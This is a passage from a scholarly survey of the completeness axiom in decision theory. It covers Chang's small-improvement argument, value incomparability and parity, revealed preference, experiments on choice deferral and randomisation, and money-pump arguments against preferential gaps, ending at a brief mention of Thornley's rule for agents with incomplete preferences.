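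The fourth explanation is ignorance. Donald Regan and Christopher Gowans hold that either one career is better or the two are equally good, and that a rational person who can't tell which should conclude only that she is uncertain. This is plausible for careers, because nobody knows how a career will turn out. But uncertainty alone does not explain premise 3. If the agent assigns probabilities to how good each career will be, and has no preference because the two are equally good on average, an extra $1,000 should make her prefer the career that offers it. Someone who explains the case by ignorance must therefore say that the agent has an exact ranking but does not know what it is.

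Chang answers with an example that leaves little room for ignorance. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. You know everything relevant to the comparison and are the authority on what tastes better to you. Jeff McMahan suggested to her that your memory of the coffee may fade by the time you drink the tea. Chang replied that the example could instead use two dresses hanging side by side.

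She also gives a version that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a particular pair:

- At a high enough salary the legal career is better than the philosophical one, and at a low enough salary it is worse.
- Adding one dollar can't turn a legal career that is worse than a very different career into one that is better. So as the salary rises a dollar at a time, the legal career must at some point be neither better nor worse.
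- If the two careers were equally good at that point, 50 cents more would make the legal career better and 50 cents less would make it worse. Those two salaries differ by only a dollar, so the careers are not equally good there.

A defender of completeness can deny the claim about the dollar and insist that there is an exact break-even salary, just as Aumann's cocoa drinker would need exact break-even odds. The claim also looks troublingly like "one hair can't make the difference between bald and not bald". Chang says the resemblance is only superficial, but this version of the argument is weakest against someone who explains hard choices by vagueness.

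### Value and preference

Most of this debate is about value, and the completeness axiom is about preference. The four explanations have different consequences for the two.

| Explanation | Is the ranking by value complete? | Are the agent's preferences complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | No | Not if they match her judgements of value |
| Parity | No, although the options are comparable | Not if parity is also an attitude she can have; otherwise they may be |
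| Vagueness | Yes, but it is indeterminate which option ranks higher | Yes, if they are vague in the same way |
| Ignorance | Yes, but people may not know the ranking | Yes, if she has a ranking she is unaware of |

An agent can believe that two careers are incomparable and still badly want one of them, so the incomparability of two options does not imply that anyone has a preferential gap. It does remove one reason for demanding complete preferences, because no fact about the options' value makes a particular preference, or indifference, correct. A defender of completeness could still hold that rationality requires the agent to form some preference, even an arbitrary one.

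On the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's theory, two options can be on a par in value even if everyone's preferences between them are complete. X is better than Y if rationality requires us to prefer X, and the two are on a par if we may prefer X and may also prefer Y. Two people could then have opposite preferences between law and music and both be rational. Rabinowicz concludes that parity is compatible with there being only the usual three attitudes: preferring one option, preferring the other and being indifferent. Johan Gustafsson replied in 2013 that if Chang's argument establishes a fourth value relation, the same argument applied to preferences establishes a fourth attitude. Chang herself thinks the usual three attitudes leave something out. A fourth attitude would still violate the completeness axiom, because an agent who had it would neither prefer one of the options nor be indifferent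 between them.

Vagueness about preferences is easier to reconcile with the axiom. If it is vague whether the agent prefers law or music, it may still be true that she has one of the three standard attitudes, with no fact about which. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, contrasts this reading of the career case with one on which her preferences are incomplete. He argues that the standard argument for transitivity succeeds if rational preferences may be indeterminate but must be complete, but not if they may be incomplete.

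Appealing to ignorance is a better defence of complete values than of complete preferences. There may be facts about a career that no one can discover in advance, but it is harder to believe that a person who has just tasted coffee and tea has an exact ranking of them that she cannot detect. The coffee and tea example counts more directly against the axiom than any other in this debate.

### Running the argument in reverse

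Raleigh points out that a defender of completeness can keep premises 1 to 3, assume completeness instead of PI-transitivity, and conclude that PI-transitivity fails. Since the agent prefers neither A nor B, completeness implies that she is indifferent between them. Yet she prefers A+ to A and does not prefer A+ to B, which violates PI-transitivity. Both arguments are valid, so an agent with these attitudes must violate either PI-transitivity or completeness. Raleigh concludes that only an independent reason for favoring one principle over the other can settle which to reject.

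The usual argument for transitivity is that agents who violate it are vulnerable to a money pump, a sequence of offers that leaves them with something worse than they could have kept. Raleigh notes that money-pump arguments for transitivity assume completeness, so someone trying to refute completeness can't rely on them. Gustafsson's result also supports this conclusion.

Other evidence is mixed. Critics of transitivity point to long series of options in which each step makes too little difference to matter but the whole series makes a large one, and to cases in which different features matter in different comparisons. There are linguistic arguments for both completeness and transitivity. Messerli and Reuter's study of how people respond to hard cases suggests that a significant majority would violate transitivity. The reversed argument may therefore describe ordinary people more accurately,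 though this doesn't show that those people are rational. Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is closer than completeness to what we ordinarily mean by choosing rationally.

The career case seems to favour transitivity in one respect. Some failures of transitive indifference occur because people can't detect small differences, such as one more grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. Here, though, the agent can detect the extra $1,000, and she prefers the career that has it. If she is indifferent between the original legal career and the philosophical one, we need to explain why an improvement she cares about doesn't make her prefer the improved legal career to the philosophical one. A defender of the reversed argument can define indifference as the absence of strict preference, but that definition doesn't explain why the preference is absent.

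The agent's strict preferences are the same whether we describe her as having a preference gap or an intransitive kind of indifference, so the same options are unbeaten on every menu. If she always picks an unbeaten option, we can't tell from her choices which description is correct.

Gustafsson and Espinoza made a different objection in 2010, arguing that the two main premises of the small-improvement argument conflict, so we should not accept both. Erik Carlson replied in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that modifying one of the premises can avoid the conflict.

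### The exact conditions for a gap

In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) show exactly how much transitivity the argument needs. They also show that an improvement is only one of three small changes that can reveal a gap. The others are a small deterioration, A−, and a neutral variant, which we can call A′. The neutral variant is similar to A, and the agent finds it exactly as good. In each row of the table below, she prefers neither A nor B to the other. The pattern in a row establishes a gap between A and B if and only if her preferences among the three options satisfy the condition on the right.

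| Change to A | Her other attitudes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, A+ | She prefers A+ to A but does not prefer A+ to B | PI-transitivity: if she prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, she prefers X to Z |
| Deterioration, A− | She prefers A to A− but does not prefer B to A− | IP-transitivity: if she is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Y to Z, she prefers X to Z |
| Neutral variant, A′ | She is indifferent between A and A′, but prefers A′ to B or B to A′ | II-transitivity: if she is indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, she is indifferent between X and Z |

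In their example of a neutral variant, a music lover compares a 1966 Bayreuth performance of *Tristan und Isolde* with the first of two concerts that Bob Dylan gave in Amsterdam in 2009. She prefers neither. She is indifferent between the two Dylan concerts but prefers the second to the opera, because Dylan sang a particularly bleak song that night. If her indifference is transitive, she can't have been indifferent between the opera and the first concert.

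Full transitivity of weak preference implies all three conditions. An argument against completeness only has to show that there is a gap somewhere, so for many purposes a weaker assumption is enough. Van Hees and colleagues prove that there is at least one gap among the three options if and only if the agent's preferences among them satisfy Suzumura consistency. Kotaro Suzumura introduced this condition in 1976. It rules out any cycle of weak preferences in which at least one preference is strict.

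If the agent is not indifferent between careers A and B, her preferences have a gap there, since she prefers neither. If she is indifferent, the gap is between A+ and B. B can't be at least as preferred as A+, because A is at least as preferred as B, so transitivity would make A at least as preferred as A+, and she prefers A+ to A. A+ can't be at least as preferred as B either, because she doesn't prefer A+ to B, and indifference between them would make B at least as preferred as A+, which we have just ruled out.

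Van Hees and colleagues give two reasons for denying that any of this threatens rational choice. First, an outside observer who knows only that the agent's attitudes fit one of the three patterns can't rule out that her preferences are complete and acyclic (her strict preferences don't run in a circle). If they are, she still has an optimal option. In the career example, she would be indifferent between B and each version of A, and both A+ and B would be optimal. Second, if she instead has a gap and her preferences are Suzumura-consistent, she can choose by strong maximality, a standard stricter than maximality but less strict than optimality.

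They go on to suggest that small-amendment arguments may reveal a problem for rational choice only if preferences are complete. Complete preferences that fit one of these patterns violate Suzumura consistency. In the career case, an agent with complete preferences prefers A+ to A but is indifferent between A and B and between B and A+. If she swaps freely when she is indifferent, she can go from A+ to B to A, and then pay to get A+ back. Suzumura consistency rules out this cycle of preferences, but it does not by itself rule out the same trades, because an agent with incomplete preferences might also be willing to swap A+ for B and B for A. Suzumura consistency does not settle whether that agent has good reason to refuse, which is a question about money pumps.

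Suppose we grant both replies, so that the argument does not single out completeness as the axiom to reject, and gaps do not prevent rational choice. An agent with the attitudes in premises 1 to 3 still cannot have preferences that are both complete and transitive, so no single utility function can represent her. Anyone who thinks that every rational agent has such a function must therefore deny that a rational agent can have these attitudes, even towards coffee and tea. Regan and Gowans deny it by appealing to uncertainty. Economists can deny it more quickly because they often equate preference with actual choice, as Raleigh observes, and the drinker will pick up one cup or the other.

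## Whether choosing makes preferences complete

Economists who follow revealed preference theory define a preference for coffee over tea as a disposition to take the coffee when both are on offer. By this definition, anyone who faces two options has a preference between them, because they will take one or the other. If this is what preference means, the completeness axiom is true by definition and harmless to assume.

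### The case from choice

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, call completeness "almost a truism" when economists use preferences to describe how consumers behave. This is more than a convenient definition, because economists want to predict what people do, and a gap in someone's preferences seems to add nothing to the prediction if she chooses anyway. Governments can't avoid choosing either, since an official who never decides between two climate policies will get the results of delay. A critic who says the official had a gap in her preferences must appeal to what she felt or said, which many economists trust less than what people do.

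Even on this interpretation, the axiom has some content. Gilboa and colleagues point out that it requires people to make the same choices under the same conditions, so repeated choices can refute it even though a single choice can't. In a 1969 passage that Cailloux and Destercke quote, Amos Tversky wrote that people who face the same pair several times often don't choose the same option every time. A defender of the axiom can attribute this to indifference or random error.

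That is harder to say about an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked two groups to choose between programmes against an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read how many lives each programme would save, and the other read how many people would die. The figures were equivalent, but the groups' choices differed in a predictable way. A defender who equates preference with choice has to say that describing a programme differently makes it a different option.

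Choices can also depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose an agent is as likely to take the Fabergé egg as the wedding album, and we add a chipped egg to the menu. She won't take the chipped egg, but she may become more likely to take the intact one. Joel Huber and colleagues reported this "attraction effect" in 1982. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, explains that the agent can't rank the intact egg against the album, so she looks for an option that beats something on the menu and that nothing on the menu beats. Once the chipped egg is added, only the intact egg passes this test. If we equate preference with choice, we have to say that the chipped egg changed her preference between the other two, but on Gerasimou's explanation she still can't rank them.

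People sometimes refuse to choose. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, couldn't decide between them and bought neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

Gerasimou uses an example to answer the obvious reply that buying neither is also a choice. A woman prefers w to x and to y, can't compare w with z, and takes an option only if she prefers it to everything else on the menu. Offered w, x and y, she takes w. Offered w and z, she takes nothing. If "nothing" counts as an option, she chose w over nothing the first time and nothing over w the second. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of consistency that prohibits such reversals. Yet she applied the same rule to the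 same preferences both times, and she took nothing the second time because she couldn't compare w with z, not because she preferred nothing to w.

Gerasimou therefore treats the assumption that the agent always chooses something as a separate axiom, which he calls decisiveness. In Kenneth Arrow's classic 1959 result, an agent's choices maximise a utility function if and only if they satisfy both decisiveness and the weak axiom. Decisiveness is reasonable for someone who must take one of two medical treatments, but much less reasonable for someone in a bookshop, who can leave without buying anything.

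The step from choice to preference is also open to question. Danan (2005) observes in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that we can infer preferences straightforwardly from choices if we assume that the preferences are complete. Without that assumption, an agent who takes the album may prefer it, be indifferent, or have a gap in her preferences. So her choice can't show that she has no gap, unless "prefers" just means "takes".

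### Savage's "is not preferred to"

Leonard Savage made completeness look trivial without mentioning behaviour, by reading the weak comparison between two options as "is not preferred to". On this reading, X is at least as preferred as Y whenever the agent does not prefer Y to X. Completeness could then fail only if she preferred X to Y and also Y to X, so anyone who agrees that this is impossible must accept the axiom.

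Like defining indifference as the absence of strict preference, the device only moves the failure from completeness to transitivity, so an agent with a gap in their preferences still has no utility function. It also fails to distinguish someone who is indifferent between two options from someone who has a gap between them, because both prefer neither and Savage's vocabulary has no word for the difference.

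It's possible to start from strict preference, as Savage's reading in effect does, and still keep the distinction. Karni and Vierø use a definition from Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni on which X is at least as preferred as Y if everything the agent prefers to X she also prefers to Y. She is indifferent if this holds in both directions. Applied to the egg and the album, the definition gives the right answer:

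1. She prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg, but not to the album. So the egg is not at least as preferred as the album.
2. She prefers a slightly better album to the album, but not to the egg. So the album is not at least as preferred as the egg.
3. She prefers neither, and she is not indifferent. She has a gap.

This is the sweetening test stated as a definition. It also removes an apparent obstacle to incomplete preferences, Schmeidler's 1971 theorem. Karni showed in 2011 that the theorem's surprising conclusion comes from defining weak preference as the absence of the opposite strict preference. With the newer definition, preferences can satisfy both of Schmeidler's continuity conditions and still be incomplete.

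### Mandler's dilemma

Michael Mandler argues that if "preference" means choice, completeness is plausible but transitivity is doubtful, and that the reverse holds if it means judgement. This creates a dilemma because the theorems that represent an agent's preferences with a utility function assume both axioms.

If preference is choice, the agent's preferences are complete, because she always takes something, but they may not be transitive. Suppose that on Monday she chooses the album over the egg plus a dollar, on Tuesday the plain egg over the album, and on Wednesday the egg plus a dollar over the plain egg. These choices form a cycle, but it is hard to find fault with any of them. On Wednesday she took the option she judged better, and on the other two days she had no judgement to go against. The usual reason for accepting transitivity is that someone who judges X at least as good as Y,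 and Y at least as good as Z, would be strangely confused to deny that X is at least as good as Z. That is a reason for her judgements to be transitive, but not for her choices to be, since she can choose without having judged between the options.

If preference is instead a judgement, there is again reason to accept transitivity, but having to choose no longer supports completeness. An agent who must choose may take one option without judging it at least as good as the other, even after considering both carefully.

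A defender who uses the first meaning to establish completeness and the second to establish transitivity has not shown that any one set of preferences has both properties. He needs a further argument. He might argue that people who choose in circles can lose money, which would support transitivity even for choices. Or he might argue that a rational agent must keep judging until she has ranked everything, which brings back the hard cases about careers and drinks. Both are arguments about rationality, and neither follows from the fact that people always choose something.

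### One ranking to justify and another to act on

Gilboa and colleagues accept that both meanings matter and give the agent two rankings, only the second of which has to be complete. The first contains the comparisons that are "objectively" rational, meaning that she could convince any reasonable person that they are right, given her own goals. The second contains those that are "subjectively" rational, meaning that nobody could convince her that they are wrong.

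They compare this to criminal and civil courts. A criminal court convicts only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so the defendant goes free by default if the evidence is inconclusive. A civil court has no such default and must find for one party or the other, even if its reasons would not persuade everyone.

In their model, both rankings come from the same set of probabilities. One option is objectively at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set, which is close to Bewley's rule. The subjective ranking orders options by their lowest expected utility, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's earlier theory. The two rankings can't conflict, because if one option does at least as well as another under every probability, its worst case is at least as good too.

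The agent with the drug ticket puts the probability of approval between 0.3 and 0.6, so she has no justified preference at prices between 30 and 60 cents. Subjectively, the ticket is worth exactly 30 cents to her, its expected value in the worst case, so she turns it down at 45 cents. An observer who saw only her purchases would find a precise break-even price of 30 cents and miss the range of prices at which she can't justify any preference.

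However, this completed ranking is not consistent with expected utility. Suppose a second ticket pays a dollar if the regulator rejects the drug. The probability of rejection is between 0.4 and 0.7, so she will pay up to 40 cents for it. The two tickets together are certain to pay a dollar, so she would pay up to a dollar for the pair, but the most she would pay for each separately adds up to only 70 cents. For anyone with a single probability for approval, the separate values would add up to a dollar. So the agent can have a complete and transitive ranking without being the expected utility maximiser that defenders of the axiom usually have in mind.

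She could also fill the gaps by averaging the lowest and highest values, which would make the first ticket worth 45 cents. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, address the same problem in social policy. A government needs a complete ranking to find out who is worst off, but incomplete preferences give only a range for each person's well-being. They derive a rule from four axioms that combines the bottom and top of each range, with a parameter that sets how much each counts. They conclude that choosing how to resolve these comparisons is an unavoidable normative decision.

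Gilboa and colleagues have a good reason for modelling the second ranking, since an adviser who identified only the justified comparisons and left the rest to chance might be appalled by the inconsistent decisions that resulted. But their model covers only part of the dispute. They assume that the agent has a definite utility function and is unsure only of the probabilities, so the model gives no method for completing a ranking of the egg and the album.

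### Preference as total evaluation

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks that one ranking is enough and that choice does not define it. He argues that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank alternatives, and subjective because they rank them as the agent understands them. They are total because they include everything that influences her choice apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. If a moral commitment stops her from selling the album, that commitment is already part of her preference.

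Hausman gives several reasons for not identifying preference with choice. A person may choose Y although she prefers X, because she wrongly believes that X is unavailable. In a game, the first player's move may determine which outcomes the second player can choose between. To work out the first player's best move, we need to know how she ranks those outcomes, even though she never chooses among them. And if preferences covered only the options on offer, we could explain any choice only by saying that the agent preferred what she chose.

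On this account, choosing does not make preferences complete. Hausman thinks that a complete and transitive ranking of everything one might face would be a remarkable intellectual achievement, and that real people don't have one. He defends completeness as an idealisation that is close enough to the truth in limited settings. Someone buying a car may have ranked all the models on her shortlist, even though she couldn't rank every car against every holiday.

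Hausman thus takes the second side of Mandler's dilemma, on which preference is judgement, and keeps completeness only as a modelling assumption. His account also allows for choices within a gap. One of his conditions is that an agent never chooses an option when she prefers another that she knows is available, and an agent who takes either the egg or the album satisfies it. Her preferences rule out some options and leave the rest open, so his account doesn't need a second ranking to explain which one she picks. But economists then can't predict her choice, which is the problem Gilboa and colleagues wanted to avoid. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has defended revealed preference theory against Hausman and denies that decision theory needs a mental notion of preference.

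### Paying to postpone or to toss a coin

A gap in someone's preferences may affect their behaviour when they can do something other than pick an option. This matters because revealed preference theorists would have some excuse for ignoring gaps that never affected behaviour. Experimenters have tried several ways of giving people an alternative to picking.

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) asked subjects to choose between a lottery and a sum of money. Subjects could commit to one of them immediately and have a small amount added to the prizes, or keep both options open for a week without the extra money. Someone who was indifferent between the two would do better to commit, since she would like either option with the extra money more than either without it. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore took a decision to wait as a sign that the subject couldn't rank the options,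 and concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". They measured a subject's incompleteness by the width of the range of sums she couldn't rank against the lottery, divided by the difference between the lottery's two prizes. For example, if someone can't rank a coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing against any sum from 35 to 45 dollars, the measure is 0.1.

The design comes close to the sweetening test, but a subject could have complete preferences today and still pay to wait because she expects to feel differently, or to need the money more, in a week. The result is evidence of incomplete preferences only if people pay for flexibility because they can't compare the options.

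Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, avoided the delay by offering a random draw, a 50–50 mixture of a bet and a lottery. About half their subjects chose the draw more than once. This is inconsistent with complete preferences if they also satisfy certainty independence, the condition that mixing both options with the same lottery does not change which one the agent prefers. Under this condition, the mixture always ranks between the bet and the lottery, so it can be among the best options only when the two tie, which happens at most once. But someone might have complete preferences that violate the condition, for example because she likes mixtures as a hedge.

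A second experiment addressed this by charging a small price for the mixture. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues' account, half of those who mixed repeatedly were never willing to pay and about a third always were. Refusing to pay fits Bewley's theory, while paying suggests that some people like to randomise. If about half of all subjects mix repeatedly, then roughly a quarter of all subjects show the pattern that suggests gaps in their preferences.

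Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva let subjects set the odds of the draw themselves, in steps of a tenth. When subjects compared a lottery with various sums of money, they randomised for wide ranges of sums. Agranov and Ortoleva warned that complete preferences that violate the independence axiom could produce the same behaviour.

Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations and found that gaps and a taste for mixtures each accounted for only a small proportion of the mixing. Most of it fitted stochastic choice, the idea that a person's choice from the same pair varies from one occasion to the next. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often change their answers when they face the same risky decision again, and that researchers often interpret this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences.

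Adeney's finding weakens the inference from mixing to gaps in preferences, but the two explanations may overlap. Qiu (2019), in *Indecisiveness*, proposes a model in which people have incomplete preferences and try to complete them, and suggests that this could explain why their choices vary.

### Letting people decline to choose

Costa-Gomes and colleagues let some people postpone choosing between ordinary goods in two experiments at the University of St Andrews, in 2013–14 and 2018. They analysed 282 subjects, each of whom saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets from a set of five. One group of 128 had to choose a headset from every menu, while the other 154 could instead select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer picked one menu for each subject, who then had to make a final choice from it. One subject in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had postponed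 at that menu lost £1 in the first experiment or 50 pence in the second, and those who changed an earlier choice lost £4 or £6.

Of the people who could postpone, 35 per cent did so at least once, typically on about half the menus. One subject chose headset v over w and y, and z over w and y, but postponed when offered v and z, and again when offered all four. An agent would behave this way if their preferences did not rank v against z and they chose only when one option beat all the others.

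The researchers found that this rule described 29 per cent of the people who could postpone better than ordinary utility maximisation did, and 81 per cent of those who actually postponed. This is a fairly easy test, because a utility maximiser never postpones, so every postponement counts against utility maximisation. It is more impressive that the rule fitted 30 per cent of the postponers without error.

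People who could postpone were also more consistent when they did choose. Seventy-one per cent of them made no choices that contradicted each other, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose every time. Part of the difference is because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After a correction for this, the scores for utility maximisation were 61 per cent in the first group and 57 per cent in the second. The contrast is sharper when we divide people by their answers to a questionnaire about indecisiveness. The table gives the share of each group who never contradicted themselves.

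| Questionnaire score | Had to choose | Could postpone |
|---|---|---|
| Least indecisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

Having to choose seems to make indecisive people inconsistent, but it makes almost no difference to decisive people. We would expect this if indecisive people had gaps in their preferences and were picking more or less arbitrarily.

People may also postpone for other reasons. In the first experiment, subjects could try out the headsets before their final choice, so some may have been paying for information. In the second they couldn't, and they postponed about as often. The first experiment also included menus with only one headset, and 58 people postponed on at least one of these, evidently for reasons unrelated to comparing headsets. The researchers excluded these 58, leaving 86 people in that group, and report that the main results hold when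 they are included. The second experiment had no one-headset menus, so it could not identify such people. A further experiment at the University of Alicante, with pairs of lotteries, found no significant overall difference in consistency between people who had to choose and people who didn't.

Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, looked for indifference instead. He showed 138 subjects 50 menus of gift cards and let them select as many items as they liked from each. Subjects who selected everything on a menu would receive one item at random, which someone indifferent between the items would have no reason to mind. The choices of 100 subjects (72 per cent) came close to maximising a utility function, and 83 per cent of those subjects had at least one tie between different items.

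This suggests that many people's preferences among everyday goods are roughly complete. But "close" allowed up to 15 of the 50 choices to be wrong, and Gerasimou, assuming that his subjects maximised utility, interpreted multiple selections as ties. A person with a gap between two gift cards might also select both. Only her choices from other menus could distinguish the gap from a tie, and with so many errors allowed, some gaps could be counted as mistakes.

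### Asking people directly

Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer asked subjects to compare a lottery with a rising series of sums of money and say at which sums they were unsure which they preferred. Subjects who were unsure also gave their best estimate of the point at which they would switch, and only this estimate affected their reward. Subjects could therefore exaggerate or hide their uncertainty without changing their reward.

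In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti asked subjects to rank lotteries and used the rankings to estimate their preferences. Subjects' payoffs depended on what these estimates predicted they would choose in questions they never saw. A false ranking could therefore cost them money, which gave them a reason to answer carefully. About 40 per cent expressed incompleteness, though not often. Incompleteness was about as common among subjects with precise beliefs as among those with imprecise ones, and about as common when the odds were known. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore attribute it more to uncertain tastes than to uncertain beliefs. If they are right, Bewley's theory, in which only beliefs are incomplete, leaves out the more important source of incompleteness. A sceptic could reply that some subjects may have declined to rank two lotteries because they trusted the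 experimenters' estimate more than their own opinion.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports departures from both completeness and transitivity in data from investment-like choices. Most theories of incomplete preferences keep transitivity, and most theories of intransitive preferences keep completeness, so neither kind accounts for both findings. Mandler in 2005, and Hiroki Nishimura and Efe Ok in 2016, had shown that a theory without either axiom is coherent. If people's judgements do form cycles, transitivity describes them no more accurately than completeness does, even when preference means judgement. But Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned in 1957 that intransitive choices often arise when people force themselves to choose between things they can't compare. One could test this by letting the same subjects abstain and seeing whether the cycles disappear.

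## Whether incomplete preferences invite loss

Having to choose does not make anyone's preferences complete, so a defender of the axiom has to explain what is wrong with incomplete preferences. One answer is that they can lead an agent to an outcome that is worse by her own standards. Like the usual argument for transitivity, this argument uses a money pump, and it assumes that the agent knows all the offers in advance.

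Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells the first published example of a money pump, from 1955. An academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. His dean charges him $20 for each swap, and after three swaps he has the contract he started with and $60 less. The dean can do this because the academic's preferences are cyclic. Incomplete preferences need not be, so it is less obvious how anyone could take money from an agent who has them.

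### Chang's money pump

Ruth Chang suggested a simple pump for gaps in 1997. Suppose the agent owns the Fabergé egg, and a dealer tells her about two offers he is going to make:

1. She may swap the egg (A) for the wedding album (B).
2. If she does, she may then swap the album for the egg with a dollar less (A−).

She has a preferential gap between A and B and another between B and A−, so neither swap goes against her preferences. But if she makes both, she ends up with A− when she could have kept A.

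An agent who was indifferent between the egg and the album would avoid the loss, because she would prefer the album to A− and refuse the second swap.

However, the agent doesn't have to lose the dollar. She can keep the egg, or take the album and stop there, without acting against any preference. Gustafsson calls a pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, so Chang's pump is non-forcing. It is also a poor way to make money, because if the agent keeps the album, the dealer has only exchanged it for her egg, which he may not have wanted to do.

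The money pump shows only that an agent with incomplete preferences may lose something through choices that each seem acceptable. To show that her preferences are irrational, a defender of completeness needs either a reason to condemn her for what she might do or a pump that she cannot avoid. Gustafsson uses a reason of the first kind to build an unavoidable pump.

### The rule of precaution

He argues that it is irrational for the agent to give up the egg in Chang's pump, even if she would then have kept the album. The argument relies on four principles:

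- Single sourings: knowingly making a sequence of choices that ends with A−, when she could have had A, violates a requirement of rationality.
- Rational decomposition: if a sequence of choices violates such a requirement, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not at fault, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Decision-tree separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on options she has already passed.
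- Future-choice independence: whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later, although it may depend on what she expects to choose.

Suppose that her preferences are rational and she makes both swaps. The first two principles imply that one of the swaps was irrational. Swapping the album for A− wasn't, because by then she could no longer get the original egg and had no preference between the album and A−. So swapping the egg for the album was irrational. The last principle implies that this swap would have been just as irrational if she had kept the album.

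Gustafsson calls the resulting rule Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Under this rule, an agent should not give up an option for a later choice between a soured version of it and another option, unless she prefers the other option to the soured version. An agent who obeys the rule keeps her egg, so Chang's pump fails, but the same caution makes her vulnerable to a longer pump.

### A pump that forces the loss

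This time the dealer announces up to four offers, and he leaves as soon as she accepts one:

1. She may pay him a dollar to go away, which leaves her with A−.
2. She may pay him two dollars to go away, which leaves her with A−−.
3. She may swap the egg for the album, B.
4. She may swap the egg for the album and pay a dollar, which leaves her with B−.

If she refuses everything, she keeps the egg and pays nothing. She has gaps between every version of the egg and every version of the album. She knows the whole list, so she uses backward induction, working out what to do by starting from the end.

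- At the last offer, she has a gap between A and B−, so she might choose either.
- When the dealer offers the album for nothing, refusing could leave her with B−, which is worse than B. She does not prefer A to B−, so precaution requires her to take the album.
- When the dealer asks for two dollars, she therefore faces a choice between A−− and B. She has a gap there too and might choose either.
- When the dealer asks for one dollar, refusing could leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−. She does not prefer B to A−−, so precaution requires her to pay.

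She pays a dollar for an egg she could have kept for free. Unlike Chang's pump, this one leaves a rational agent no choice if rationality requires precaution, and the dealer doesn't risk ending up with an egg he doesn't want. If small sums never turn her preferential gaps into preferences, he can add rounds at the beginning and charge her a large sum.

A well-known weakness of backward induction is that it is not clear why an agent should trust herself to choose rationally at a point she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson assumes only that she remains rational, and trusts herself to, at points she can reach without an irrational choice. He then shows that she can reach the last offer only by refusing the album, which precaution would already have made irrational. Similar reasoning shows that she can't rationally reach the offer of the album, and then that she can't rationally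 reach the demand for two dollars, so her only rational choice is to pay the first dollar.

### The assumptions

The table lists the premises needed for each argument. For Chang's pump, the conclusion is that the agent may lose through choices that are individually acceptable.

| Assumption | Content | Does Chang's pump need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity to souring | A gap survives some small souring of at least one of the options | Yes |
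| Symmetry | If a gap survives a small souring of one option, it also survives a small souring of the other | No |
| Possibility | Someone could really make these offers in this order | Yes |
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free | Yes |
| Decision-tree separability | Options already passed do not affect what is rational now | Yes |
| Single sourings, rational decomposition and future-choice independence | As above; together with separability they yield precaution | No |
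| Backward induction | The agent predicts her later choices and takes them into account | No |
| Preferential invulnerability | If some preferences would force a violation of rationality in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation | No |

The first of these stipulates what counts as a gap, but symmetry is a substantive claim, and it can fail at the edge of a gap. If the egg is so valuable that the slightest improvement would make the agent prefer it to the album, then the slightest damage to the album may also make the agent prefer the egg, while slight damage to the egg leaves the gap open. This does little to help a defender of gaps, because a gap of any width also contains pairs away from its edge, and the dealer can use those.

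Under preferential invulnerability, it does not matter that nobody is likely to meet such a dealer. Gustafsson holds that whether someone is rational should not be a matter of luck, so preferences that fail in one possible situation are defective in every situation. He is therefore making a claim about rationality, not predicting that people with gaps in their preferences will lose money.

He also makes the axiom less demanding by treating a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one compared them. He likens this to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. Someone who has never thought about two remote options may therefore still have complete preferences, as long as she would rank them on reflection. This interpretation also blocks the reply that an agent could escape the pump by ranking the egg and the album once she had to choose between them.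 If she would rank them then, her preferences had no gap to begin with. If they did have a gap and she must change them to avoid a loss, he takes the argument to have succeeded.

The 2022 book's arguments for three other axioms depend on this one. Its pump for transitivity assumes completeness, its pump for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and its argument for continuity assumes all three. He describes the continuity argument as only almost a money-pump argument, because the exploiter has to accept a tiny risk. An agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a gap between X and Z violates transitivity, but his case against her is simply his case against gaps. His argument against circular strict preferences does not assume completeness, so it would survive if the pump for gaps failed.

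### Thornley's policy

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed that agents with incomplete preferences can protect themselves from loss by following a simple rule of never choosing an option if they have already turned down one they prefer to it. He proposed the rule in an argument about how advanced AI systems will behave, but it applies to any agent that can remember what it has refused.

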